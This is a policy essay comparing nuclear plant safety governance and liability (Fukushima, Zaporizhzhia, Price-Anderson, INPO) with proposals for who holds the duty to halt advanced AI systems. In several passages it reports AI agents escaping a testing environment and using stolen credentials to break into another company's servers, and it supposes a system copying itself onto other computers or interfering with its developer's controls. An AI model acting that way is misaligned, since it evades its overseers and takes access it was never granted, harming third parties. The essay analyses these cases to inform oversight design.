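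Hanbit had nearly everything that the system of written limits is supposed to provide: a numerical limit, instruments showing that power was more than three times the limit, and a required action written in the licence. The reactor was stopped late because people in the control room did not know the rule, so better training would have helped more than a clearer statement of which company was responsible.

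### Seawater at Fukushima Daiichi

The reactors at Fukushima Daiichi had already shut down automatically when the dispute over cooling with seawater began. On 12 March 2011, the day after the tsunami, reactor 1 had lacked adequate cooling for many hours, fresh water was running out, and a hydrogen explosion had wrecked the upper part of its building. The plant could pump in seawater instead, but the salt would ruin the reactor for commercial use.

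The plant manager, Masao Yoshida, had the pumps and the people to inject seawater. TEPCO's head office in Tokyo could give him instructions, and ministers were also involved. Workers began pumping seawater shortly after seven in the evening. Within about half an hour, a TEPCO executive stationed at the prime minister's office phoned Yoshida and told him to stop because the prime minister had not yet agreed. The discussion there included whether seawater might restart the chain reaction. Head office accepted the instruction. Yoshida announced over the video link that he was halting the injection, but he had quietly told his staff to keep pumping, and they did.

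The dispute did not interrupt cooling, but only because the manager disobeyed and hid that he had. If he had obeyed, the fuel would have been left without water while people in Tokyo talked.

The commission that Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up to investigate the accident criticized the prime minister's office for intervening directly, which had disrupted the chain of command. It also found that the division of responsibilities between the parties was ambiguous. According to the IAEA's advisers, the commission's report found that the root causes were "cultural and institutional" and that the whole safety system had been ineffective. The confusion during the emergency was thus part of a wider failure that began long before the tsunami.

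Japanese law made TEPCO responsible for its plant, but this did not settle the argument over the seawater, because the manager, head office and the executive at the prime minister's office were all part of TEPCO. A rule that names a company leaves open who inside it makes the final decision, and the company's most senior people may be the furthest from the hazard. American emergency rules let a senior operator approve a departure from the licence without asking the regulator first. An equally clear rule at Fukushima might have allowed Yoshida to refuse openly.

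### Zaporizhzhia and two claims to the operator's role

Ukraine and Russia disagree about which company is responsible for the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, so checking who holds the licence does not settle the question. Russian forces seized the six-reactor plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. Energoatom, a Ukrainian state company, holds the licence under Ukrainian law, but in October 2022 Russia declared the plant its federal property and assigned the operator's role to a Russian company.

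The reactors had stopped generating electricity by September 2022, and the later dispute was about how far to shut them down. In a hot shutdown the chain reaction has stopped but the cooling water stays near its operating temperature, so the plant can still supply steam, for instance to treat waste or heat a nearby town. In a cold shutdown the water is below boiling point, so staff have more time to respond if cooling fails. That time is valuable because the plant is in a war zone and has repeatedly lost its outside power.

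In June 2023 Ukraine's regulator ordered all six reactors at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant into cold shutdown. The regulator had authority under Ukrainian law but could not enforce the order at the site, where the people in control answered to Russia. They kept at least one reactor in hot shutdown for most of the following ten months. All six were in cold shutdown by April 2024. IAEA monitors at the plant could observe and advise but could not give orders to the control room.

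The competing claims contributed to the delay, but so did the site's need for steam, which the people running it wanted to keep producing with a reactor. At an ordinary plant, the regulator could still have threatened to suspend or revoke the licence. The Russian-appointed managers did not recognize the plant's licence, so that threat would have meant little to them.

### Operators that stopped themselves

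One operator in Sweden and one in Japan stopped reactors without waiting for an order. On 25 July 2006, an electrical fault outside Forsmark 1, a Swedish reactor, disturbed its power supply, and two of its four backup diesel generators failed to supply power. OKG, the company that ran the Oskarshamn plant further south, then checked whether its own reactors could suffer the same failure. About a week after the event, it shut down two of them because it could not show they were safe from it.

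OKG and FirstEnergy had each learned of a serious fault at a similar plant, and neither could be sure that its own reactors were free of it. OKG treated the uncertainty as a reason to stop, while FirstEnergy argued that it did not justify stopping early. Both companies had prime responsibility for their plants, so that responsibility cannot explain the difference. The explanation may be their managers, their finances or the cost of the particular shutdown.

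In January 2026 TEPCO started reactor 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its first restart of any reactor since the Fukushima accident. An alarm sounded in the control-rod equipment within hours, and the company soon decided to shut the reactor down and investigate. The decision was easier than OKG's in one respect, because the reactor had barely begun to run, but it was embarrassing because the public was watching closely.

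### What a list of failures cannot tell

Most of these cases are on record because something went wrong. GAO studied Salem, Millstone and Cooper because two senators were worried about them. A shift supervisor who promptly trips a reactor over a puzzling reading seldom attracts an inquiry, so the total number of occasions on which a reactor should have been stopped is unknown. These cases therefore can't be used to calculate how often reactors are stopped late, whether responsibility is clear or disputed.

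The NRC's request in August 2001 is closer to a fair sample, because twelve reactors received the same warning on the same day. By 1 November, according to the Inspector General, ten of the twelve had inspected their nozzles or decided to shut down for an inspection by the deadline. D.C. Cook 2 in Michigan received 19 extra days because it had been shut down for a time earlier in the year, and Davis-Besse received 47. The NRC had drafted two orders but did not need to issue any. Ten out of twelve is a good result for a system that relies on the licensee, but some of the ten already had shutdowns planned for that autumn, so complying was little extra burden for them.

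At Davis-Besse, Salem, Millstone and Cooper, people spent years failing to recognize a danger or to act on faults they knew about. At Hanbit, staff did not know what the rule required. Uncertainty about which company was responsible did not cause the delay at any of these plants, so naming the licensee more emphatically would have helped little. At Fukushima and Zaporizhzhia, by contrast, people received conflicting instructions about a hazard they already understood. A rule that settles who decides could have helped there, provided it also reached the people at the controls and everyone with power over them accepted it.

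## What gives the responsible company a reason to stop

OKG and FirstEnergy had the same responsibility for their reactors, but only OKG stopped promptly. Having a duty to stop doesn't make a company want to stop. A nuclear licensee's motives come from the cost of an accident, pressure from other operators, its own safety staff, and the fairly low cost of stopping. An AI developer has weaker versions of most of these, and it faces one pressure to keep going that a nuclear licensee doesn't.

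### Who pays after a nuclear accident

In the early years of nuclear power, governments wanted reactors, but builders, suppliers and investors feared claims that could ruin them. Ordinary law would also have required victims to prove which of many companies had caused the accident through carelessness. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Principles and Practice of International Nuclear Law* (2022) describes the special rules governments adopted to solve both problems. These rules appear in the Paris and Vienna conventions on nuclear liability and in the national laws of most countries with nuclear power.

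Liability is strict, so victims have to show only that a nuclear accident caused their loss, not that the operator did anything wrong. It is also exclusive, which lawyers call channelling. All claims go to the operator, and a supplier whose faulty part caused the accident owes the victims nothing, even if it was negligent. The operator can recover money from a supplier that accepted nuclear liability in its contract, and in some cases from a person who caused the damage deliberately. The operator must also carry insurance or other financial security, and most countries cap the amount it can owe.

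The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 achieves almost the same result in a different way. A court can hold a supplier legally liable, but the operator's insurance pays. The Nuclear Energy Agency calls this economic channelling.

| Rules | What the operator must cover | What comes after that |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention, as revised | At least €700 million | Public funds under the Brussels Supplementary Convention, up to a total of €1.5 billion |
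| Vienna Convention, as revised in 1997 | At least 300 million special drawing rights (about $400 million), of which public funds may supply half | Depends on national law and other treaties |
| United Kingdom | €700 million from 2022, rising each year to €1.2 billion | Public funds, as under the Paris and Brussels conventions |
| United States | $500 million of insurance for each site | Up to about $158 million from each of 95 reactors, then a surcharge of up to 5 percent, then whatever Congress decides |

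The Paris and Brussels amounts come from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021). The British cap was only £140 million before 2022, according to a legal briefing co-written by Dobson. The American figures are in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, which puts the whole pool at more than $16 billion. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear liability protocols ratified to strengthen compensation rights* explains that the state generally acts as insurer of last resort beyond the operator's limit.

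Governments have historically required no more cover than private insurers could sell at a price operators could pay, so these amounts are not estimates of how much damage an accident could do.

Liability for damage is separate from prime responsibility for safety, although both fall on the operator. Principle 1 concerns preventing accidents and leaves suppliers with safety duties of their own. The liability rules determine who compensates the victims, and they release suppliers almost entirely. A manufacturer of a defective valve could therefore break its contract and face prosecution without owing the victims anything. An operator could also buy all the required insurance without making its reactor any safer.

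### What an accident costs the licensee

Insurance makes liability a surprisingly weak reason to stop an American reactor. The average site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for its liability cover in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A reactor producing 1,000 megawatts earns about as much in a day if electricity sells for $50 per megawatt-hour:

1,000 megawatts × 24 hours × $50 = $1.2 million per day

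The licensee responsible for an accident would not pay much more in compensation than other licensees. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that the owners of all large reactors split the cost of damage above the first $500 million equally per reactor. If an accident did $10 billion of damage, insurance would pay $500 million, and the owners would pay the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. A company that owned only the reactor that failed would pay 1 percent of the total.

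The company would also lose its reactor. At $1.2 million a day, a reactor that runs 90 percent of the time would sell about $7.9 billion of electricity over its remaining 20 years, before costs. American licensees must carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilizing and cleaning up a damaged site, but this insurance does not replace the lost sales. A company deciding whether to stop therefore has far more to lose from the loss of the reactor than from its share of the victims' compensation.

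The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which partly melted a reactor's core, fits this pattern. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs over the following decades, while the owner lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for only about three months.

An AI developer does not risk losing its own equipment in an accident the way a reactor operator does. If a model helps someone attack a power grid, its weights and data centres are undamaged, and it could be back in service the next day. Customers might leave and regulators might intervene, but the accident would not automatically destroy what the developer was trying to protect by carrying on. Liability would therefore have to provide more of the motive to stop than it does in the nuclear industry.

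### Trout's proposal for AI developers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a version of the nuclear rules for AI. Developers of the most advanced models would have strict, exclusive and capped liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The criteria for identifying these events could include the amount of money lost, the type of technical failure, the use of weapons such as biological agents, and harm to critical infrastructure. Developers would also have to buy insurance.

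Trout chooses developers because earlier research found that they can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. Deployers can do less to prevent it as models become more autonomous and as developers come to know more about the systems than deployers do.

Insurance matters because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer could pay at most $50 billion, and that running a suspect model for another week carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage. Stopping for the week would cost the developer $15 million.

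| Who does the sum | Expected loss from running another week | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| Society, which bears all the damage | $50 million | Stop |
| Uninsured developer, which can pay $50 billion | $5 million | Keep running |
| Developer and insurer together, with cover of $200 billion | $20 million | Stop |

A liability cap need not encourage carelessness. A company's assets already limit what it pays, so a cap well above those assets, backed by compulsory insurance, increases the amount at stake. Trout doubts that a cap much above a figure such as $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly make them do less.

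The third line of the table depends on the insurer knowing about the problem that week. Developers would normally pay the premium in advance, so another week of running would cost them nothing extra unless the insurer could see the problem and raise the premium, or the policy required a stop. Trout expects insurers to monitor developers closely. Nuclear insurers already send specialized engineers to inspect plants, and with so few accidents to learn from, an AI insurer would need to do the same. But his proposal is about paying for damage, and does not cover when a developer must halt a system or who can order it to.

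Compulsory insurance would also help with overconfident developers. The developers that succeed may be those that most underestimate the risks, because they take chances that others refuse. Such developers may discount the possibility of having to pay for an accident later, but they would have to pay an insurance premium now.

Private insurers may not be able to sell $200 billion of cover. That is 400 times the $500 million they provide for an American nuclear site, after nearly seventy years of experience. Trout leaves strictly uninsurable risks to government schemes, which he discusses elsewhere. His claim that insurers would do much of a regulator's work is most plausible for losses they can afford to cover.

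A later paper, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), also draws on the layered nuclear arrangement, but predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident" and how much cover incidents of different severity need. Trout's definition raises this kind of problem because it includes near misses. A near miss is the best time to stop a system, because nobody has been hurt yet, but it may leave no victim with a loss to claim. Ordinary compensation would then give the developer no reason to act, although a regulator could fine the developer or the insurer could raise its premium.

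Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, suggest that a cap on liability could encourage developers to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily, with a federal body certifying their practices. They also want developers to record how they weighed risks against each other, and why. Such a record would make a decision to keep a system running easier to examine later. They point out that the cap in the Price-Anderson Act limits what victims can collect but not the harm.

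### What channelling does to everyone else's care

Exclusive liability also removes a reason for other companies to be careful, a problem that Trout's answer on caps does not address. A pump manufacturer that can never owe victims anything has less to lose from a bad weld. The nuclear industry makes up for this with inspections, contracts and the licensee's right to refuse the pump.

Channelling all liability to an AI developer would often protect other companies that could stop part of the system themselves. A host, for example, may see that a customer's machines are attacking other computers. If all claims go to the developer, the host loses money by disconnecting the customer and saves nothing by preventing the damage. A deployer that has connected a model to its payment system is in the same position. A rule meant to make the developer more careful could leave the developer as the only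 party with a financial reason to act, even when it cannot see what the host sees.

Lawmakers could reduce this problem by channelling liability only for catastrophic losses and leaving ordinary law in place for smaller ones, which seems to be what Trout intends. They could also copy the nuclear conventions and let a developer recover money from a host that had accepted liability in its contract. Or they could punish a host for ignoring a clear warning, regardless of who compensates the victims. A fine would keep some pressure on the host without making victims sue several companies.

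Strict liability has an advantage when a company is unsure whether to stop. Under a rule based on fault, managers may worry that a sudden halt will look like an admission of fault. If the company has to pay whether or not it was at fault, they have less reason to keep running a system they have doubts about just to avoid looking at fault.

### Operators that inspect one another

American licensees share damage above $500 million equally, so each has a reason to worry about the others' safety. In the $10 billion example, the owners of the 94 reactors that had no accident would pay a total of $9.4 billion. They could also lose public support. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Three Mile Island had "brought nuclear development to a halt", including at companies that had nothing to do with the accident.

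The industry responded in 1979 by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that operates an American nuclear power plant has belonged to it since. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how teams that include staff from other companies visit each plant, compare it with standards that often go beyond the law, and give it a numerical grade. The teams brief the chief executive in person. In 2006 the companies lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments of this kind.

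If a company does not respond, INPO's chief executive approaches the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board. If that fails, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which would limit its ability to buy insurance. INPO had never done this by 2007. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the nuclear companies own together, also sees INPO's reports. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, a plant's grade is one factor in what it pays for insurance.

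INPO has no legal power to order a shutdown, but in its first 15 years it used this pressure to persuade some companies to shut down plants, or to delay starting them, until they had resolved particular safety issues. It can also go to the people who do have that power. Trout cites a case in which managers ignored warnings, INPO shared the warnings with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

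The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators founded after the Chernobyl accident, sends similar teams to plants around the world. The IAEA's advisers count these visits as the third of four layers of protection within the industry. The first two are the licensee's own checks and the rest of the national industry, and the fourth is review by outside bodies such as the IAEA.

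Plants improved greatly after INPO began its work. A typical American reactor had six automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, and by 2007 most had none. Reactor output rose from 63 percent of the maximum to a median above 91 percent. INPO reported these figures itself, and they do not show how much of the improvement it caused. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy organization, also credits the companies' own safety culture and the NRC.

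The main strength of peer review is candor, which INPO encourages by keeping its reports confidential. Members also avoid using the reports in lawsuits. But this confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a grade was too generous. INPO had been evaluating plants for more than twenty years when workers found the hole at Davis-Besse, and its reviewers had missed it too.

### Peer pressure among AI companies

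The nearest AI counterpart is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its founding aims were to support safety research, identify good practice and share knowledge with governments and others, but not to inspect members or warn their boards. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested some of each other's released models and published the results. This was closer to peer review, but it examined the models and not how the companies' managers decide whether to stop.

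Outside evaluators do some of this work when a company invites them. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. An evaluator can be more independent than a competitor, but METR had no insurer behind it that could make OpenAI pay for ignoring its findings.

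AI companies also have a weaker shared interest in each other's safety than nuclear companies do. A major accident could bring strict new laws for all of them, so each has something to lose from the others' mistakes. But an accident at one developer might also send its customers to another. A power company rarely gains much when a distant reactor shuts down, and many American utilities had their own territories when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Some have since begun to compete, but INPO reported that they still shared safety information.

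A common insurance pool could strengthen the shared interest. If five developers had to cover the $15 billion now spread across 95 reactors, each would owe $3 billion after an accident at any one of them, which would give them all a strong reason to send inspectors to one another. But each would also have to show its closest rivals how its models work and when it plans to release them, and none of them may be willing to do that. INPO's members agree not to use what they learn for commercial advantage, but a competing AI developer's secrets are probably worth more than another reactor operator's maintenance methods.

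### Safety overseers and the board

Outside pressure works slowly, and the people who could stop a system tomorrow work for the company. The IAEA's 2017 advisers wanted internal safety overseers who would handle safety policy, assessment and inspection, and who might report directly to the board in exceptional cases. Managers would also take advice on important questions from a safety committee that included independent experts. That way, the manager who has to meet a production target would not be the only person with a say.

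The advisers expected the board to question executives about safety, even though its members might not understand the technical details. They noted that the board also has a duty to protect shareholders' investment in the plant, so its financial and safety duties often require the same decisions. Preventing an accident that would destroy the reactor serves both. An AI company's board has a weaker financial reason to prevent an accident, because the model may well survive it.

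Workers are the "first line of defence" in this scheme because they are often the first to notice a problem. They should normally report it to their managers, who should respond quickly enough that nobody needs to report it elsewhere. American regulations forbid nuclear licensees from firing or otherwise punishing employees for raising safety concerns.

OpenAI has bodies that resemble some of these, including a Safety Advisory Group. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes another, the Safety and Security Committee, which was chaired by Zico Kolter, a board member and Carnegie Mellon professor, and no longer included the chief executive, Sam Altman. His absence brings the committee closer to the nuclear advisers' idea of independence, but whether it could make him halt a profitable model would depend on its powers and on how the rest of the board behaved.

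### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but gave few details.

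The three researchers disagreed. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR about the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter, the researchers said he had been careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the researchers had sent the letter to OpenAI's leadership and that they published it the day before the company responded. In it, they said they feared that the company's handling of the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

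It is unclear from the public accounts who was right. A company that holds dangerous technical information has to enforce rules about sharing it, as a nuclear licensee does, but it could also use those rules as a pretext for silencing critics. Neither account includes a request by the researchers that OpenAI halt a system, so the case is not evidence that OpenAI punishes people for making such requests.

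The next employee who wants a halt will ask what happened to colleagues who worked on safety, and cannot see the evidence from the investigation. Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, some staff may conclude that contact with an outside evaluator is risky. Korbak's account makes this worse, because METR was the body OpenAI itself had asked to investigate. An independent person who could examine the evidence in confidence and publish a conclusion would reassure staff more than either side's statement can.

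### What a stop costs

Staff find it easier to recommend a stop when it is cheap. A reactor that earns $1.2 million a day loses about $8.4 million in revenue if it stops for a week. The company still has to pay its staff and may have to buy electricity elsewhere to meet its contracts, but it can use the remaining fuel later. When the reactor restarts, its electricity is as good as anyone else's and sells at the market price. The loss is roughly proportional to the length of the stop, so managers can estimate it and investors can understand it.

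Careful operation also reduces the number of stops. A plant that maintains its pumps has fewer unplanned shutdowns and sells more electricity, which helps to explain why safety and output improved together. AI developers have the same motive to fix some faults, since customers don't want a model that deletes the wrong files. But a model's abilities can also make it dangerous. The ability to find weaknesses in a customer's software would also help a criminal, and customers may pay more for the more dangerous version.

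A developer can lose more than sales during the halt, because its customers can move to a rival and stay there. Suppose it sells $30 billion of services a year and withdraws all its models for a week. If 2 percent of its business leaves for good, and would otherwise have stayed for three years, the cost is:

sales lost during the week + later sales to customers who left = $0.6 billion + (2% × $30 billion × 3) = $2.4 billion

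Three quarters of this hypothetical loss comes after the models are running again. But few halts would need to be so large. A developer may be able to switch customers to an older model or disable one tool, much as control room staff can reduce a reactor's power. Most customers might hardly notice.

A company that pauses the training of a new model loses no current revenue, because the model earns none yet, but it still pays for idle machines and may lose its lead. A company that paused for a month would lose first place if it were two weeks ahead, but not if it were six months ahead. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which close races are especially dangerous. In that model, investment in safety can even increase risk by encouraging companies to deploy less mature systems sooner. Kierans and colleagues also warn that competition pushes AI companies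 to put capabilities ahead of thorough safety work.

Because AI developers are racing each other, a developer's managers may sincerely believe that if they pause, a less careful company will build the same system first and everyone will be less safe. A nuclear licensee can't make this argument, because shutting down one reactor does not make the next one more dangerous. The argument is convenient for any developer that wants to keep going, and each can make it about the others, but it can be true. A developer that accepted it would think it was right to continue, and might not stop even if its insurance premium rose.

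The argument is much weaker when the developer's own system is already doing harm. If its agents have broken into another company's servers, a rival's lack of care is no reason to leave the agents running.

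## Which organization could hold the duty for an AI system

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, there was little doubt that OpenAI should switch the agents off, because it had built them, was testing them and controlled them. But if the same agents had been working for a bank, on machines rented from a third company, each of the three companies could have waited for another to act.

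People can look up who holds a reactor's licence. AI systems generally have no such licence, so the duty has to be assigned using the fallback in Principle 1, which places prime responsibility on whoever is responsible for the activity that creates the risk, with or without a licence.

Which organization holds the duty depends on what counts as the activity. The IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* list the production, use, import and export of radiation sources among the activities they cover. A factory that makes a source for radiotherapy and a hospital that treats patients with it therefore carry out separate activities, and each has prime responsibility for its own. Training an AI model, offering it to customers and using it to pay invoices are likewise different activities, so different companies can be responsible for different dangers from the same model.

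A developer that serves its model from machines it controls both designs the system and runs it. It therefore has more in common with a vendor that operates its customers' reactors from one control centre than with a reactor's designer, which hands the reactor over to somebody else and has only secondary responsibilities under Principle 1.

| Arrangement | Who is likely to know of a danger | Who can stop the system | What keeps running | Whose activity it is |
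|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in training or internal use | Developer | Developer; host, if the machines are rented | Older models; anything the system has already set going elsewhere | Developer's |
| Model served by its developer from rented data centres | Developer; host, in outline | Developer; host, on its own machines | Copies on other hosts' machines | Developer's |
| Model built into a deployer's product | Deployer, for its own use; developer, for the model's general faults | Deployer, for its product; developer, by refusing requests; host | The same model in other products | Deployer's for the product; developer's for the model |
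| Open-weight model run by strangers | Each person running a copy; developer, from tests before release | Each person, for their own copy; hosts, on their own machines | Every other copy | Each person's for their own copy; developer's for the release |

### Training and internal use: the case for the developer

A model in training has no customers, so the developer's staff are usually the only people who could notice a danger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that if dangerous properties arise at all, they are likely to arise during training. In that case, rules that apply only once a customer uses the model would come too late.

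Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover large developers as companies, instead of particular models or uses. One of their reasons is that a threshold based on training computation can exclude capable models. SB 1047, a California bill that failed in 2024, would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. The same year, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below that threshold. Models of this kind also do better when they have more computing power to work through each question, which a training threshold does not measure. They therefore suggest a trigger such as a company's total yearly spending on AI research. They think only five to ten American companies produce the most advanced systems.

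Placing a halt duty on the company has a practical advantage, because a duty that applied to one model could lapse when the developer replaced that model a month later. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what the companies should have to do, including whether they should have a duty to halt. Their spending threshold would miss a small company that built something dangerous cheaply. Principle 1 has no minimum size, although the IAEA wants the strictness of regulation to match the size of the risk.

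A survey of experts also supports giving the duty to the developer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. Over three rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and change their answers. They rated how responsible each of seven kinds of actor was for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose models received a median of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, while infrastructure providers, which include hosts, scored comparatively low. Saeri and colleagues explain that a safeguard in the model can reduce many risks at once, whereas deployers and users may act too late or on too small a scale to prevent the worst harms.

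The survey gives limited support for a developer's halt duty. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high as developers, and the survey had no question about who should halt a system. Its definition of responsibility also combined how far an actor should lead, whether it has the skills and resources to help, and how much it contributes to the harm. A host could score low because it causes little of the harm, even though it can switch the system off.

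Developers can also object that they make general-purpose tools. This is a reasonable objection to liability for everything their customers do, but a weaker one to a halt duty. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes a general reluctance to hold the makers of such tools liable when the tools have substantial lawful uses. Computer makers, for example, aren't sued when a criminal plans a robbery on a laptop. But a laptop maker normally can't switch off a laptop it sold last year, while a developer that serves its own model can refuse the next request. During training, there is also no customer who could be responsible instead.

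### Rented data centres: the case for the host

The developer still runs the model once it has customers, but if the developer rents the machines, the company that hosts the model can also end the service. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should use this power. The most advanced models need tens of thousands of specialized chips, which relatively few companies can supply, so regulators could regulate much of the industry through its hosts.

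Airlines already check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and banks keep records and block illegal payments. A host could likewise record who its customers are, check roughly what they are doing and cut off those that break the rules. Regulators would then have some evidence that did not come from the developer. The NRC had no such evidence at Davis-Besse, where it relied on FirstEnergy's account of its own inspections.

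The host could still cut off the machines if an AI system had interfered with the developer's controls or if the developer's managers refused to act.

However, a host can see only part of what its machines are doing. From billing records, electricity use and network traffic, it can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or serving one, and estimate how much computing this takes. Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that a host could easily close a customer's account but could not single out a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. They thought further technical work might remove this limitation.

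Suppose a developer runs twenty models on one host's machines, and one of them starts copying itself onto other companies' computers. A victim complains to the host. If the host cannot tell which machines are running the faulty model, it has to shut down all twenty, including one that a hospital uses. The host might well hesitate to do that, whereas the developer could withdraw only the faulty model. If the developer rents from three hosts, it could also keep the model running on the other two after one host shuts it down.

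Heim and colleagues strongly advocate a role for hosts, but they want hosts' duties to add to developers' duties without replacing them. They don't propose giving hosts prime responsibility.

### How far a host resembles a nuclear supplier

On this view, the host is the counterpart of a nuclear supplier. It provides something the developer cannot do without and has duties of its own, but it does not decide what the developer builds. The two companies already divide security work in a similar way. The host typically protects the buildings, hardware and network, while the developer protects its own data and controls which of its staff have access.

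The comparison between a host and a pump manufacturer starts to fail on control. The manufacturer cannot shut down a reactor and has little part in the plant's daily running after delivering the pump. A host continuously supplies an AI system with power, cooling and computing, and can withdraw them all.

A haulier may be a better match than a pump manufacturer. Under Principle 1, firms that carry radioactive material have lesser responsibilities. The driver can stop the lorry at any time but cannot open the sealed container and may know little about what is inside. The power to stop something therefore does not by itself give a company prime responsibility for it, but it is a good reason to give the company some duty to act, especially after a clear warning.

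Ownership is a second difference. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that many leading AI companies either ran large data centres or partnered with companies that did, such as OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. The hosts had also invested in these developers. A nuclear licensee is supposed to reject defective equipment from a supplier, but an AI developer would find it harder to reject a host's inadequate service if the host owned part of the developer and few other companies could provide enough computing power.

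A host that owns part of a developer loses money on both rent and its investment when the developer halts a model. This resembles the conflict of interest that Guerra and Khlaaf see in AI companies' nuclear investments. But a host with a large stake can also put pressure on the developer's managers. It might persuade them to halt a model without having to shut down the machines, which an ordinary supplier could not easily do.

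Some companies, such as Google, both develop AI systems and host them, so no outside supplier could switch the machines off if the company's managers would not. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to computing that a company provides for itself, so that it could not avoid them by claiming to have no customer. This would produce records for a regulator, but it would not provide a second company willing to switch the machines off.

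### A deployer's product

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to pay invoices and the agent starts paying some of them twice. The bank is likely to notice first, and it can cut the agent off from the payment system within minutes. It also knows which payments cannot wait, such as staff wages. Under the IAEA's test, paying the invoices is the bank's activity, and the bank chose to let software do it.

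Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) support this view in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, which examines the EU's AI Act and British rules on online platforms, data protection and finance. They call a company like the bank a "user", and use "deployer" for firms that adapt a model before it reaches the user. They argue that regulators have to treat the bank as "the primary responsible actor" because it governs the setting in which the AI works on its behalf, even though it cannot control everything the AI does. The bank should also set technical limits on what the agent can do, since checking the agent's decisions afterwards is not enough.

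The nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the UK (ONR) and the US (NRC) expect a nuclear plant's operator to manage the risks of an AI tool, such as one for turbine maintenance.

But Reed and colleagues also explain why the bank may be unable to do this well. A supplier may have kept a risk confidential or not know about it, or the risk may appear only when several companies' software works together. Knowledge is split between the developer, which knows the model's weaknesses, and the bank, which knows how it plans to use the model. They cite Fraser and Suzor's argument that accountability makes sense only if the same party has both knowledge and control, and conclude that neither side has both. A nuclear licensee is supposed to solve this problem by employing people who understand the design, but a bank can hardly do the same for a large AI model.

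In addition, the bank can stop only its own use of the model. Suppose 200 banks use the same model and each sees one strange payment in a month. Each could easily dismiss it as a clerical error. A developer that heard about all 200 would have good reason to withdraw the model, but it would hear about them only if the banks reported them. It therefore makes sense for deployers to stop their own products and for the developer to deal with faults that many products share.

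### Sharing the duty

If one company has the knowledge and another has the control, it seems sensible for them to share responsibility. Reed and colleagues suggest considering how much each company contributed to the risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. The bank would still have primary responsibility, but its suppliers would also be accountable for their part.

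British financial regulation already does some of this through contracts. A financial firm that outsources its computing must make sure that the supplier discloses developments that could seriously affect the service, cooperates with the regulator and allows access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial customers. Since 2025, the Treasury has also had a scheme for designating suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Reed and colleagues expect the few major suppliers of AI models to become candidates for designation once financial firms depend on them. They also expect suppliers to resist making promises about agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. Microsoft, a large host, funded their research, though their proposals would bring AI suppliers under more regulation.

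Sharing the duty also reflects how AI causes harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a harm can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto end users, which can work badly when those users have little practical control.

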